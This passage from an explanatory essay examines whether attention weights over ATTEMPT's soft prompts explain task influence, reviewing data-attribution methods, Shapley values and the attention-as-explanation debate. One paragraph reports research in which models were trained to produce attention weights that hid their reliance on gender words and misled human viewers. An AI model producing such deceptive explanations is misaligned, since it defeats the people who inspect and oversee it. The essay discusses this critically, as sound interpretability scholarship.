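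But tasks interact, since two may teach the same thing or be useful only together. Zhang and colleagues' kernel surrogate allows for this by predicting the result for a new selection of tasks from the results for similar selections. It measures the similarity of two selections as e^(−γd), where d is the number of tasks in only one of the two selections and γ sets how quickly similarity falls as d grows. To save training runs, they estimate most results from gradients, with average errors between 0.4% and 2.4% in four settings.

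They tested the methods on random selections of training data or examples and correlated the predicted results with the real ones. A correlation of 1 would mean that a method ranked all the selections correctly.

| Method | Addition | Quadratic formula | Film-review examples | Coin-flip examples | Robot tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| Linear surrogate | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
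| Kernel surrogate | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

In the arithmetic columns, a small transformer learned sums that wrap around at 97, as hours do at 12. The next two columns concern examples placed in the prompt of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, with no further training. Only the last column, which covers ten tasks for a simulated robot, concerns whole training tasks. The kernel surrogate did best in every column, but its correlations in the two language settings were only 0.37 and 0.54. The results are encouraging for whole tasks, although one robot benchmark provides little evidence about source prompts.

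#### Attribution in multitask learning

*Measuring Fine-Grained Relatedness in Multitask Learning via Data Attribution* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapts influence functions to models that learn several tasks at once. Some parameters in such a model belong to one task and others are shared, so an example from one task can affect another task only through the shared parameters. The method estimates the effect of removing one training example or a whole task.

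Tu and colleagues tested their estimates on ten artificial tasks with 100 training examples each, retraining a linear model without each task in turn. The average rank correlation between the estimates and the retraining results ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, depending on the target task. Linear models are much easier cases for influence functions than T5. Tu and colleagues also caution that the estimates may become less accurate when the removed task has a lot of data, as MNLI does.

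They also found that effects vary within a task. When they removed the individual examples their method rated most harmful, average accuracy on a collection of office photographs rose from 91.7% to 93.6%. A single score for a whole source task can therefore hide a mixture of helpful and harmful examples.

### One output or the average

Zhang and colleagues' F(s) is an average over a test set, whereas the strong claim concerns individual outputs. Suppose leaving SST-2 out of training changes the model's labels for 100 of 1,000 Yelp reviews, 50 from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right. Accuracy stays the same, so the leave-one-out score for accuracy is zero, even though those 100 labels depended on SST-2.

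Something similar could be true of the Yelp results above. If ordinary prompt tuning is wrong on 4.9% of a set of reviews and ATTEMPT is wrong on 3.3% of the same set, their labels differ on between 1.6% and 8.2% of the reviews.

We can easily define the score for a single output instead. In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) point out that performance on a test set is usually a sum over its items, and they define a data source's value for each item separately. These values should then add up to the source's value for the whole set.

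Measuring the training effect on a single output is harder because training involves chance. Two runs on the same data can produce different models if their initial parameters or order of examples differ. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) therefore treats the effect of data as a change in the distribution of outputs over many runs. Suppose a review gets the label "positive" in 90% of runs with SST-2 and in 55% of runs without it. SST-2 clearly has an effect, but a randomly chosen run with it and a randomly chosen run without it would give the same label 54% of the time.

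The average over runs can also miss an effect. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one training example shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run.

*MAGIC* (2025) instead studies one specific trained model. It holds the random choices fixed, so the output can vary only with the training data. This is closer to the strong claim, which is about a system that already exists. But a result for one set of random choices may not carry over to another. *f-INE* (2025) reports that current influence scores are extremely sensitive to such choices, so deleting data that looked unimportant in one run may cause problems in the next.

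Averaging over runs takes a lot of compute. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effect of removing each of 50 training examples from the data for a small version of GPT-2. For each of 50 random seeds, this took one run with all the data and one without each example, or 2,550 runs in total. Estimates from LoGRA, an existing attribution method, had a correlation of only about 0.36 with the measured effects. Removing a whole task should usually have a larger effect than removing one example, so fewer runs might be enough for ATTEMPT.

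### Two interchangeable prompts

Removing one prompt at a time fails to show what each contributes when another prompt can replace it. Suppose a target task has two source prompts, A and B, which carry the same useful information. Accuracy is 0.50 with neither prompt and 0.90 with A, B or both.

The leave-one-out scores of A and B are both 0.90 − 0.90 = 0. Someone who concluded that neither prompt mattered and deleted both would lose 40 points of accuracy. The same problem can arise with payments for training data. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) notes that two copyright owners with nearly identical data would both get scores close to zero.

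The prompt weights might be 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. If every split between the two gives the same accuracy, training doesn't favor this split over its reverse, and the weights may depend on how the attention module was initialized. A reader would credit A based on the heat map but neither task based on the leave-one-out scores.

A linear surrogate doesn't solve the problem either. The best linear fit to the four accuracies gives each prompt 0.20 and predicts 0.60 with neither prompt, 0.80 with one and 1.00 with both. Each prediction is off by 0.10 because B's contribution depends on whether A is present.

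#### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value to divide the gains of a joint venture among its contributors. It handles substitutes by averaging what each contributor adds over every order in which they could join. Whichever of A and B joins first raises accuracy by 0.40, and the other then adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives each prompt 0.20, and these shares add up to the whole gain of 0.40.

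For n contributors and a performance score V, the value of contributor i is

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [V(S with i) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|).

The sum runs over every set S of the other contributors, |S| is the size of that set, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. For prompt A, S is either empty or contains only B, so φ = ½ × (0.40 + 0) = 0.20.

Ghorbani and Zou apply this to training data. They argue that a fair rule should give no credit to a source that never changes performance, give equal credit to sources that always contribute equally, and add up across performance scores. In a test on data with deliberate labelling errors, checking the lowest-valued examples first would have found the errors soonest with Shapley values. Leave-one-out scores worked reasonably well for one of three models and about as well as random inspection for the other two.

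An exact calculation requires every combination of contributors, and ATTEMPT's six source prompts have 64. Measuring the prompt effect takes 64 runs of the finished system per input, and measuring the training effect takes 64 training runs, each of which may need repeating to average out chance. Ghorbani and Zou reduce the computation by sampling random orders of contributors and stopping early in each order once further additions hardly change the result.

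The Shapley value is still one rule among several. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) explains that it is the only rule that meets four conditions, including efficiency, which requires the shares to add up to the total. Someone who only wants to rank the sources may not need efficiency, and dropping it allows other rules. The Banzhaf value, for example, gives every combination of the other contributors equal weight. With three interchangeable prompts and the same total gain of 0.40, the Shapley value gives each about 0.13 and the Banzhaf value gives each 0.10.

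A contributor's value generally depends on what else is present. Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, study groups of interchangeable training examples. In their model, every example in a group of two or more has a leave-one-out score of zero, and its Shapley value equals the value lost by removing the whole group, divided by the group's size.

They show why neither number is a safe guide to choosing data. When they picked the ten examples with the highest Shapley values from data with ten groups, those examples covered only 6.0 groups on average. A method that re-evaluated the remaining examples after each pick covered 9.7. Someone choosing source prompts by their individual scores could likewise pick several redundant ones.

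#### When there is no single answer

The same difficulty arises with everyday causes. Under the simplest test, A caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without A. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, apply this test to an election that a candidate wins 11–0. No single vote passes, because the candidate would still win if any one vote changed.

They solve this by counting how many other things would have to change before the vote became decisive. If that number is N, the degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1). In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides first, so each vote has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each vote for the winner is already decisive, so it has a degree of 1.

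Suppose an answer is right if either prompt A or prompt B is present. A becomes decisive after one change, removing B, so its degree of responsibility is 1/2. The same holds for B. Degrees of responsibility need not add up to one. In the 11–0 election they total 11/6, while each voter's Shapley value would be 1/11.

| Measure | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt weight | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Leave-one-out score | 0 | 0 |
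| Shapley value | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The degrees in the table assume that A and B work in the same way. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) distinguishes overdetermination, as when two fatal shots arrive at the same time, from preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and stops another from operating. In Chockler and Halpern's example of preemption, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's throw has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and Billy's has 0, although the bottle would still have broken if either one of them had not thrown.

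If prompts A and B are interchangeable, T5 might use A and need B only when A is absent, or it might use both at once. In the first case, it is reasonable to say that A drove the answer, and the weight of 0.9 points to the right prompt. In the second, no single prompt drove it. Removing A, B or both gives the same accuracies in the two cases, so telling them apart would require looking inside T5. A leave-one-out score of zero therefore doesn't prove that a large weight is wrong. But if the two prompts are true substitutes, the correct explanation is that either would have been enough, and two weights with a fixed sum can't represent that.

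## The dispute over attention weights as explanations

Researchers have tested attention weights over words far more thoroughly than weights over prompts. In 2019 Jain and Wallace argued that weights over words don't explain a model's output, and the dispute that followed produced many tests that could also apply to ATTEMPT. The case against attention has three premises:

- Faithful weights should roughly agree with other measures of how much each word matters.
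- If very different weights would have given the same output, the weights don't explain it.
- Removing the items with the largest weights should change a decision sooner than removing other items.

Attention weights did poorly by all three standards, but critics have questioned whether this means that the weights explain nothing.

Most early experiments used recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. A recurrent network reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary, so the vector it produces at each word can carry information about the rest of the text. A final layer turns the attention-weighted sum of these vectors into a prediction.

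### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace trained recurrent networks with attention on ten datasets, covering text classification, question answering and entailment. For each test example, they compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how quickly the prediction changes when the word's input vector changes slightly, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out measures how much deleting the word changes the prediction.

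They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of word pairs in a text that the two measures put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. A tau of 0.40 means that the measures agree on the order of 70% of pairs.

The table shows the average tau between attention and each measure, with a range where the classes differ. The last column is for a simpler network that processes each word without using its neighbours.

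| Dataset | Gradient, recurrent network | Leave-one-out, recurrent network | Gradient, simple network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDb (whole film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Diabetes (hospital records) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
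| Anemia (hospital records) | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| CNN (questions about news articles) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| SNLI (entailment) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

With the recurrent network, attention agreed only modestly with the other measures. On the posts about baseball and hockey, the tau between attention and the gradient was 0.08, which means they put 54% of word pairs in the same order, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

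A defender of attention can reply that the other measures are imperfect too. Leave-one-out misses the influence of words that can replace each other, as it did with the interchangeable prompts. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to a word, which may poorly predict the effect of removing it. Jain and Wallace agree that neither measure is a gold standard, and say that how high the correlations should be is subjective.

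This reply is much weaker because gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other more than they agreed with attention. On average, tau between gradients and leave-one-out was more than 0.2 higher than tau between attention and leave-one-out. SNLI was the only exception. The low correlations with attention are also less likely to come from noise in the order of unimportant words, since that noise should have affected the other two measures as well. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accept this part of the case as convincing in *Attention is not not Explanation*, the best-known response.

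A better defence is that gradients and leave-one-out measure the effect of the word itself, whereas an attention weight multiplies the vector at the word's position, which may hold information from the whole text. Jain and Wallace suspect that this difference explains the low correlations. The much higher correlations in the simple network, where no information moves between positions, support their view. The low correlations are therefore a good reason not to explain a prediction by shading words according to their attention weights. They are weaker evidence on whether a weight reflects the importance of the vector it multiplies, which is the more relevant question for prompts.

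### Different weights, same output

It seems wrong to credit the words that got a network's attention if the network would have made the same prediction with its attention on different words. Jain and Wallace tested for this in their trained networks by shuffling the attention weights among the words of each text 100 times, keeping everything else fixed, and recording the median change in the prediction. Many predictions hardly changed, even when one word had started with a very large weight. For the negative film review in which "waste" stood out, the median change in the predicted probability was 0.006.

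They also searched for the weights that differed most from the model's own while moving the prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets that put all their weight on different words. On many examples, the search found weights whose divergence was close to the maximum. For the film review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the predicted probability that the review was positive stayed at 0.01.

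The Diabetes records were a partial exception. When the network predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing the weights usually changed the prediction. A few words in those records are nearly conclusive, so the prediction depends on whether they receive attention.

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, show why the weights often matter so little. The final layer in these networks is linear, so the prediction's logit splits into a weighted sum:

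logit = a₁z₁ + … + aₙzₙ,

where aᵢ is the attention weight at word i and zᵢ is the logit that the network would produce if that position had all the attention. Suppose three positions have z = 3.0, 2.9 and 3.1. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a logit of 3.00 and a probability of 0.95. Moving the 0.8 to the last position gives 3.07 and a probability of 0.96. If the values were 6, 0 and 0 instead, the same move would lower the probability from 0.99 to 0.65.

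Recurrent networks tend towards the first pattern because they spread information about the prediction across the vectors for the whole text. On AG News, Tutek and Šnajder found that putting all the attention on a single position would have given the predicted class an average probability of 0.89. When nearly any word's vector can produce the prediction alone, changing which words get the weight has little effect on the prediction.

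#### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Wiegreffe and Pinter object that the search set attention weights freely, whereas in a working model a trained module computes them. The search did not show that a trained module would produce the alternative weights. It also found new weights separately for each example, so many different sets of weights could give the same output. The average IMDb review has 179 tokens, and their weights only have to reproduce one number, the model's output.

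They also argue that the weights can be an explanation even if other weights would have led to the same output, because "existence does not entail exclusivity". This is right, but the defence works only if the weights actually produced the output, as Suzy's rock broke the bottle. Showing that requires evidence beyond the weights themselves.

The disagreement is partly about what "explanation" means. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that if an explanation only has to be plausible, the existence of alternative explanations is no objection. If it has to identify which words were responsible for the output, they think asking for uniqueness makes sense. The strong claim about ATTEMPT is about which training tasks were responsible for the output, so the objection can't be dismissed by choosing the weaker definition.

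#### Four tests of trained attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran four tests of their own on the classification tasks. They scored the networks by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both false alarms and misses.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained networks with equal attention weights on every position. This lowered F1 only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. They dropped both tasks, concluding that they couldn't settle the dispute because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

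Next they trained eight more networks from different random starting points to see how much attention weights vary by chance. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST. For Diabetes records without a diabetes diagnosis, they varied widely between runs, which makes it less impressive that a search could find very different ones.

They also gave fixed attention weights to a much simpler network that processes each word without its context. If a recurrent network's weights pick out useful words, they should help the simple network too. For the final test, they trained a second recurrent network, the adversary, to match the first one's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. The adversary's weights come from one module that has to work for every example, unlike the weights found by search.

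| Network and attention weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Recurrent, adversary's weights | 0.775 | 0.942 | 0.823 | 0.906 |
| Simple, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple, weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
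| Simple, weights from the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple, weights from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better on all four datasets with the recurrent network's weights than with the weights it learned itself. It did much worse with the adversary's weights on three of them. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention weights from ordinary training contain real information about which words are useful. The comparison is slightly biased towards this conclusion, because the adversaries in the last row had more extreme weights than those in the third row, and the one for Diabetes scored only 0.690 itself.

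But the third row shows that trained networks with quite different attention can predict just as well. The divergence between their attention weights and the original ones averaged at least 0.4, out of a maximum of 0.69. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this should worry anyone who expects attention to give the one faithful explanation of a prediction. Tutek and Šnajder doubt that the adversary test proves much either way. Copying the first network's predictions, including its mistakes, may push the adversary towards similar attention, and a large divergence doesn't show whether the new weights are a bad explanation or another good one.

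The simple-network test shows that attention finds useful words. This is similar to the weak claim about ATTEMPT, where the heat map suggests that the attention module finds related tasks. The test doesn't show that the recurrent network's own predictions depended on those words in proportion to their weights.

Researchers can also train models to produce misleading attention weights. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models whose weights hid their reliance on certain words, such as words that indicate gender, with little loss of accuracy. People who saw the weights wrongly believed that the models ignored gender. Because these models were deliberately trained to mislead, we can't infer from them how often ordinary training has the same result.

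### Removing the items with the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, ask only whether a weight reflects the importance of the vector it multiplies, rather than comparing weights with words. They describe this as the lowest standard that attention might have to meet. To remove a vector, they set its weight to zero and scale up the other weights so that the total is still one. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum of the vectors would shrink towards zero in a way that never happened in training.

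They worked with Yahoo questions sorted by topic, and with IMDb, Amazon and Yelp reviews sorted by rating. In one design, the network forms a vector for each sentence and attention then weights the sentences, usually ten or fewer. They removed either the sentence with the largest weight or one chosen at random:

- In 84% to 90% of documents, neither removal changed the label.
- In 8% to 12%, only removing the sentence with the largest weight changed it.
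- In roughly 1% to 3%, only removing the random sentence changed it.

The sentence with the largest weight tended to be more important than a randomly chosen one. But in most documents no single sentence was decisive, so a heat map that highlighted one sentence would have wrongly suggested that the model's output depended on it.

Serrano and Smith then removed items one after another until the label changed. If attention ranks items by importance, removing those with the largest weights first should change the label after few removals. They compared this order with a random order and one based on gradients, which here measure how quickly the network's score for its chosen label rises as each attention weight increases. They also tried ordering items by the product of weight and gradient.

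The attention order usually needed fewer removals than the random order but more than the gradient order. In ten of the 16 models whose vectors included context from other words, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order on more than half the documents. In all 16, the gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did.

The usual reply is that documents are repetitive. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough for the right label, so removing the most heavily weighted one changes nothing. This is a fair answer to the single-removal results, and the same problem arises with the two interchangeable prompts. It doesn't explain the comparison between orders, because the gradient order gave smaller sets on the same documents. Serrano and Smith don't treat gradients as the correct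 ranking. They only need an order that does better than attention to show that attention isn't the best available guide, and they call attention a noisy predictor of importance.

### Weights without a direction

An advantage of gradients over attention weights is that gradients can be negative. For example, if a model gives a negative label to a review that mentions good service and horrible food, the words about service may have large attention weights even though they make that label less likely.

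Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, checked how often this happens. For each example, they removed the item with the largest weight and measured the model's confidence in its original prediction. If confidence rose, the item had been lowering it, and they counted a violation. They averaged over three ways of removing items to reduce the influence of any one of them.

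| Score used to pick the top item | Yelp | AG News | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Weight × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Weight × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

On Yelp, the item with the largest weight counted against the prediction in 31% of cases. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the lack of negative weights, but the second row suggests there is another cause. Using the size of the gradient, which doesn't indicate direction either, halved the rate on Yelp and cut it by three quarters on AG News. So the largest attention weights also seem to fall quite often on items with little influence, whose small, accidental effects can count for or against the prediction.

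The violation rates rose as the researchers added layers to the networks. They also found that common measures of faithfulness, such as how far confidence falls when many of the top items are removed at once, did not detect these violations.

### Attention and Shapley values

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) prove in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* that attention weights can't be Shapley values except in a trivial case, and that leave-one-out scores almost never are. Shapley values divide a total among contributors, so they might seem a natural way to interpret weights that sum to one.

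Shapley values add up to the payoff, so the payoff in their proof for attention has to be the total attention. But removing an item doesn't reduce the attention that the others give, because softmax shares it among the items that remain. An item that receives attention without giving any would have a Shapley value of zero, although its weight is positive. An item that gives attention always adds one to the total, so all such items would have the same value, however much attention they received.

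Attention flow has been proposed as an alternative to using attention weights directly as explanations. It treats a transformer's attention weights as the capacities of pipes running from layer to layer and calculates the largest flow that could pass through them. Within one layer, the flow through each item is its Shapley value if the payoff is defined as the total flow.

This result is weaker than it sounds. The method calculates the flows once, with every item present, and treats removing an item as subtracting its flow. The numbers in any list are Shapley values if the payoff is defined as the sum of those present. Raw attention weights would also be Shapley values if the remaining weights stayed the same after a removal. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022), which extends the method to more kinds of transformer, calls its own version of the link to Shapley values trivial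 and argues that the earlier construction may treat equal contributors unequally.

The relevant payoff for the strong claim is the model's output, and attention weights and flows don't determine how that output would change if one of the items were removed.

### When attention did better

In the early results, attention was more informative when the vectors it weighted had not already exchanged information. The last column of the correlation table shows this, and Serrano and Smith found the same with removals. When their networks used word vectors with no context, it took far fewer removals to change the label. Attention also did about as well as gradients or better, though multiplying the two together was still often the best guide.

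Attention was also a better explanation on tasks that needed it. Replacing the learned weights with equal ones lowered the recurrent network's F1 by 0.069 on Diabetes but only 0.004 on AG News, and altering the weights changed the Diabetes predictions when the records contained clear evidence of the disease. But *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2022) found that even when only one part of the input determines the answer, a model can be accurate while its attention points to the wrong part. Training methods that encourage sparse weights, with most at or near zero, helped.

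Tutek and Šnajder tried to make attention more faithful by changing the training. One of their methods penalizes a recurrent network when the vector at a word is too far from that word's input vector, which limits how much the network can spread information about its prediction across the text. On IMDb, replacing the learned weights with equal ones after training lowered F1 by 10.0 points out of 100 in the ordinary network and by 56.2 points in the penalized one. The penalty itself lowered F1 by only 1.2 points. On SST, replacing the weights lowered F1 by 2.8 points in the ordinary network and 7.0 in the penalized one.

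So the modified networks depended much more on their attention weights. This dependence is necessary for the weights to explain anything, but it isn't sufficient. Scrambling all the weights could make a network perform much worse even if its largest weight doesn't mark the most influential word. Tutek and Šnajder also describe faithful weights as those that fall on words a human reader would consider relevant, which is closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg mean by plausible. In ordinary networks, stacking more recurrent layers weakened the dependence. With three layers, making the weights equal lowered the IMDb score by only 1.2 points.

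Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, tested a related method on five kinds of network, including the transformer BERT. The method multiplies each word's vector by a learned score that ignores context. To measure faithfulness, they deleted the top-ranked word and counted how often the label changed. With one common form of attention, the simplest version of the method raised this rate from 11.7% to 14.0% when they ranked words by weight times gradient, but lowered it from 8.4% to 7.3% when they ranked by weight alone. The method improved explanations that combine attention with other information, but it did not make the raw weights more faithful.

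### Tests on current language models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small classifiers of a kind rarely built today. Recent work has moved from inspecting attention in such classifiers to changing it in language models that generate text. Kadem and Zheng (2026) review this shift in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. They treat pictures of attention as a source of hypotheses and argue that only an intervention can show which components drive a model's behaviour.

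The usual intervention switches off an attention head, which is one of a layer's parallel sets of attention weights together with the information it passes on. Kadem and Zheng describe successful uses of this method, such as altering selected heads to reduce toxic output. Attention layers therefore clearly affect a model's output, but a head's effect depends on the information it moves as well as on its weights, and researchers had to intervene to find the important heads.

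According to the same review, interventions can mislead because many heads do similar jobs, so removing one may change little even if the model was using it. Later layers can also compensate for a missing head. Setting a head's output to zero may put the model in an unusual state, so some researchers replace the output with its average over many texts.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives a recent example of uninformative weights. It examines a language model that is told not to use a particular word but sometimes uses it anyway. In cases where the model was strongly inclined to use the word, the overall attention pattern didn't distinguish failures from successes. The average weight on the word's mention in the instruction was 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes, and the average weight on "do not" was 0.006 in both. These averages cover all heads and layers, so they could hide differences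 in a few of them.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, directly changed the attention weights on articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which might help a model carry information across a sentence. They added a constant to these tokens' attention scores in every layer of four models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. The weights rose by 16% to 24% in the models and at the short distance they checked.

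The change should have helped if attention to these tokens were limiting the models. GPT-2 and the smaller of two LLaMA models showed no significant improvement. The larger LLaMA model got worse, though this result comes from only two runs. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances in the text and got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, for a net effect of about zero. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly reflects computation done elsewhere, and that these tokens matter because of the information in their vectors.

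This evidence is only suggestive. The increase was small in absolute terms, such as from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in the smaller LLaMA model, and Dangal and Shakya did not confirm it at the longer distances that account for much of the null result. Pushing every layer in the same direction is also crude, since one head may need more attention on a comma and another less.

Their other argument against attention is weaker. They had models retrieve a name from earlier in a text and say that the results run opposite to how quickly attention fades with distance. But in the comparison they emphasize, the model whose attention faded less retrieved better, as one would expect. At 80 tokens, average attention had faded by 82% in OPT-1.3B and by 90% in the smaller LLaMA model, and OPT-1.3B beat the distractors in 84.0% of trials, compared with 58.5% for the LLaMA model. It is harder to explain through attention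 why both models retrieved better at 80 tokens than at 10, although attention had faded far more. However, the spacing between the names changed too, so this doesn't isolate the effect of attention.

As of 2026, the burden of proof is on anyone who interprets raw attention weights as causes. Weights often carry some information about an item's importance, and in simple networks they can carry a lot. But a large weight doesn't establish that an item influenced the output, and the recent intervention experiments give no reason to expect weights to be more reliable in larger models.

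### What carries over to prompts

ATTEMPT avoids some of the problems with attention over words. Its six source prompts are trained separately and stay fixed, so they aren't mixed before the attention module weights them. This makes them like the word vectors in the simple networks, where attention weights worked best as explanations. Prompts from related tasks can still overlap.

Having only seven items also leaves less room for alternative weights than a review with 179 tokens, but it doesn't make the weights unique. Because the seven weights sum to one, six of them can vary freely, and keeping the probability of "positive" constant generally reduces that to five. Other blends should usually give the same probability, though they may not be as extreme as moving all the attention from "waste" to "was".

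Attention weights over soft prompts also don't show whether a prompt made the model's answer more or less likely. The weights are all positive, so the SST-2 prompt could have a weight of 0.67 and still make the answer less likely. The task label on a weight doesn't show this either.

The largest difference between the early classifiers and ATTEMPT is what happens after the weighted sum. In the classifiers, a single linear layer turned the sum into a prediction, so each position had its own logit zᵢ and contributed exactly aᵢzᵢ to the result. Even there, the weight alone was a poor guide because it left out zᵢ. In ATTEMPT, the blended prompt goes through all of T5 before the model produces an output. A source prompt has no fixed zᵢ, since its effect can depend on the text and on the rest of the blend.

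## From prompt weight to task influence, step by step

Getting from "the SST-2 prompt has a weight of 0.67" to "the SST-2 task drove this answer" takes four premises:

1. A prompt's weight measures its share of the blend.
2. The system's behaviour fixes the weights, so another system that behaved the same way would have the same weights.
3. A source prompt carries knowledge of its own task and little else.
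4. A source task affects the output only through its source prompt.

A claim about the training effect needs all four premises, while a claim about the prompt effect doesn't depend on what the source prompt contains or on how else its task could have influenced the model.

### The weight as a share of the blend

ATTEMPT multiplies each source prompt by its weight, and a reader can correct the target prompt's displayed weight by adding one. But these coefficients are shares of the blend only if the numbers in each prompt are about the same size. A prompt of small numbers can add less to the blend with a weight of 0.67 than a prompt of large numbers adds with 0.24. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues make this point about the attention heads inside transformers in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020). A head multiplies a vector for each token by that token's weight, so they measure the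 token's contribution by the length of the weighted vector (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers).

Kobayashi and colleagues tried this on the transformer BERT, with 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier work had found that many of BERT's heads give very large weights to a marker that separates paragraphs, yet changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. In their test, the marker's vectors tended to be short where its weights were large, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so the products of weight and vector stayed small. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06.

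Measuring vector length also helped in a system that translates German into English. Researchers paired each English word with the German word that had either the largest weight or the longest weighted vector, then compared the pairs with those chosen by people. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% for weights and 25.0% for lengths.

In BERT, vector lengths typically ranged from 0.78 to 1.22 times the average for their head. If ATTEMPT's prompts varied by the same amount, weights of 0.67 and 0.24 could become contributions of 0.52 and 0.29, and the order would stay the same. But in BERT's most variable head, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest, and variation that large could reverse almost any order. The source prompts are public, so anyone can measure their sizes in a few minutes.

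Size also affects the weight itself. Doubling every number in a prompt doubles its pooled version and therefore its score. If three prompts have scores of 2, 1 and 0 after division by the temperature, the middle prompt gets a weight of 0.24. Doubling its numbers raises its score to 2 and its weight to 0.47. That weight now multiplies numbers twice as large, so the prompt's contribution to the blend almost quadruples. Weight and size therefore reinforce each other for a prompt with a positive score in ATTEMPT, whereas they tend to cancel out for BERT's separator.

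Size matters especially at the default temperature, which Asai and colleagues set to 768 times e, or about 2,088. At that temperature, two scores must differ by about 2,088 for one weight to be 2.7 times the other. Because layer normalization keeps the network's output in a steady range, differences that large probably require large numbers in the pooled prompts or a large learned factor.

Even a weight corrected for size would be an imperfect measure of a prompt's share of the influence. If one prompt adds 3 to some position in the block and another subtracts 3, their large contributions cancel out in the blend. Kobayashi and colleagues also measure vectors after the head has transformed them, whereas ATTEMPT's blend has not yet passed through any part of T5. The frozen model may then amplify some directions and nearly ignore others.

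#### Share and usefulness

A prompt can make up a large share of the blend without having a large effect on the output. This could be true of the SST-2 prompt if each unit of it raised the logit for "positive" by 0.1, while each unit of the QQP prompt raised it by 1.0.

| Prompt | Weight | Usefulness per unit | Effect on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| QQP | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 |

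The QQP prompt has half the weight but five times the effect. Training won't necessarily correct this mismatch. It would increase the prompt's weight if that improved the answers, but a prompt that works in small amounts doesn't need a large weight. Once the model gives the right answers with high probability, training changes little.

The table also oversimplifies by treating each prompt's usefulness as fixed. In T5, raising a prompt's weight from 0 to 0.1 can have a different effect from raising it from 0.1 to 0.2.

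This premise is the easiest of the four to repair. Adding one to the target prompt's weight and multiplying every coefficient by its prompt's size gives a reasonable measure of how much each prompt contributed to the blend, but not of how the blend affected T5's output.

### Whether the system's behaviour fixes the weights

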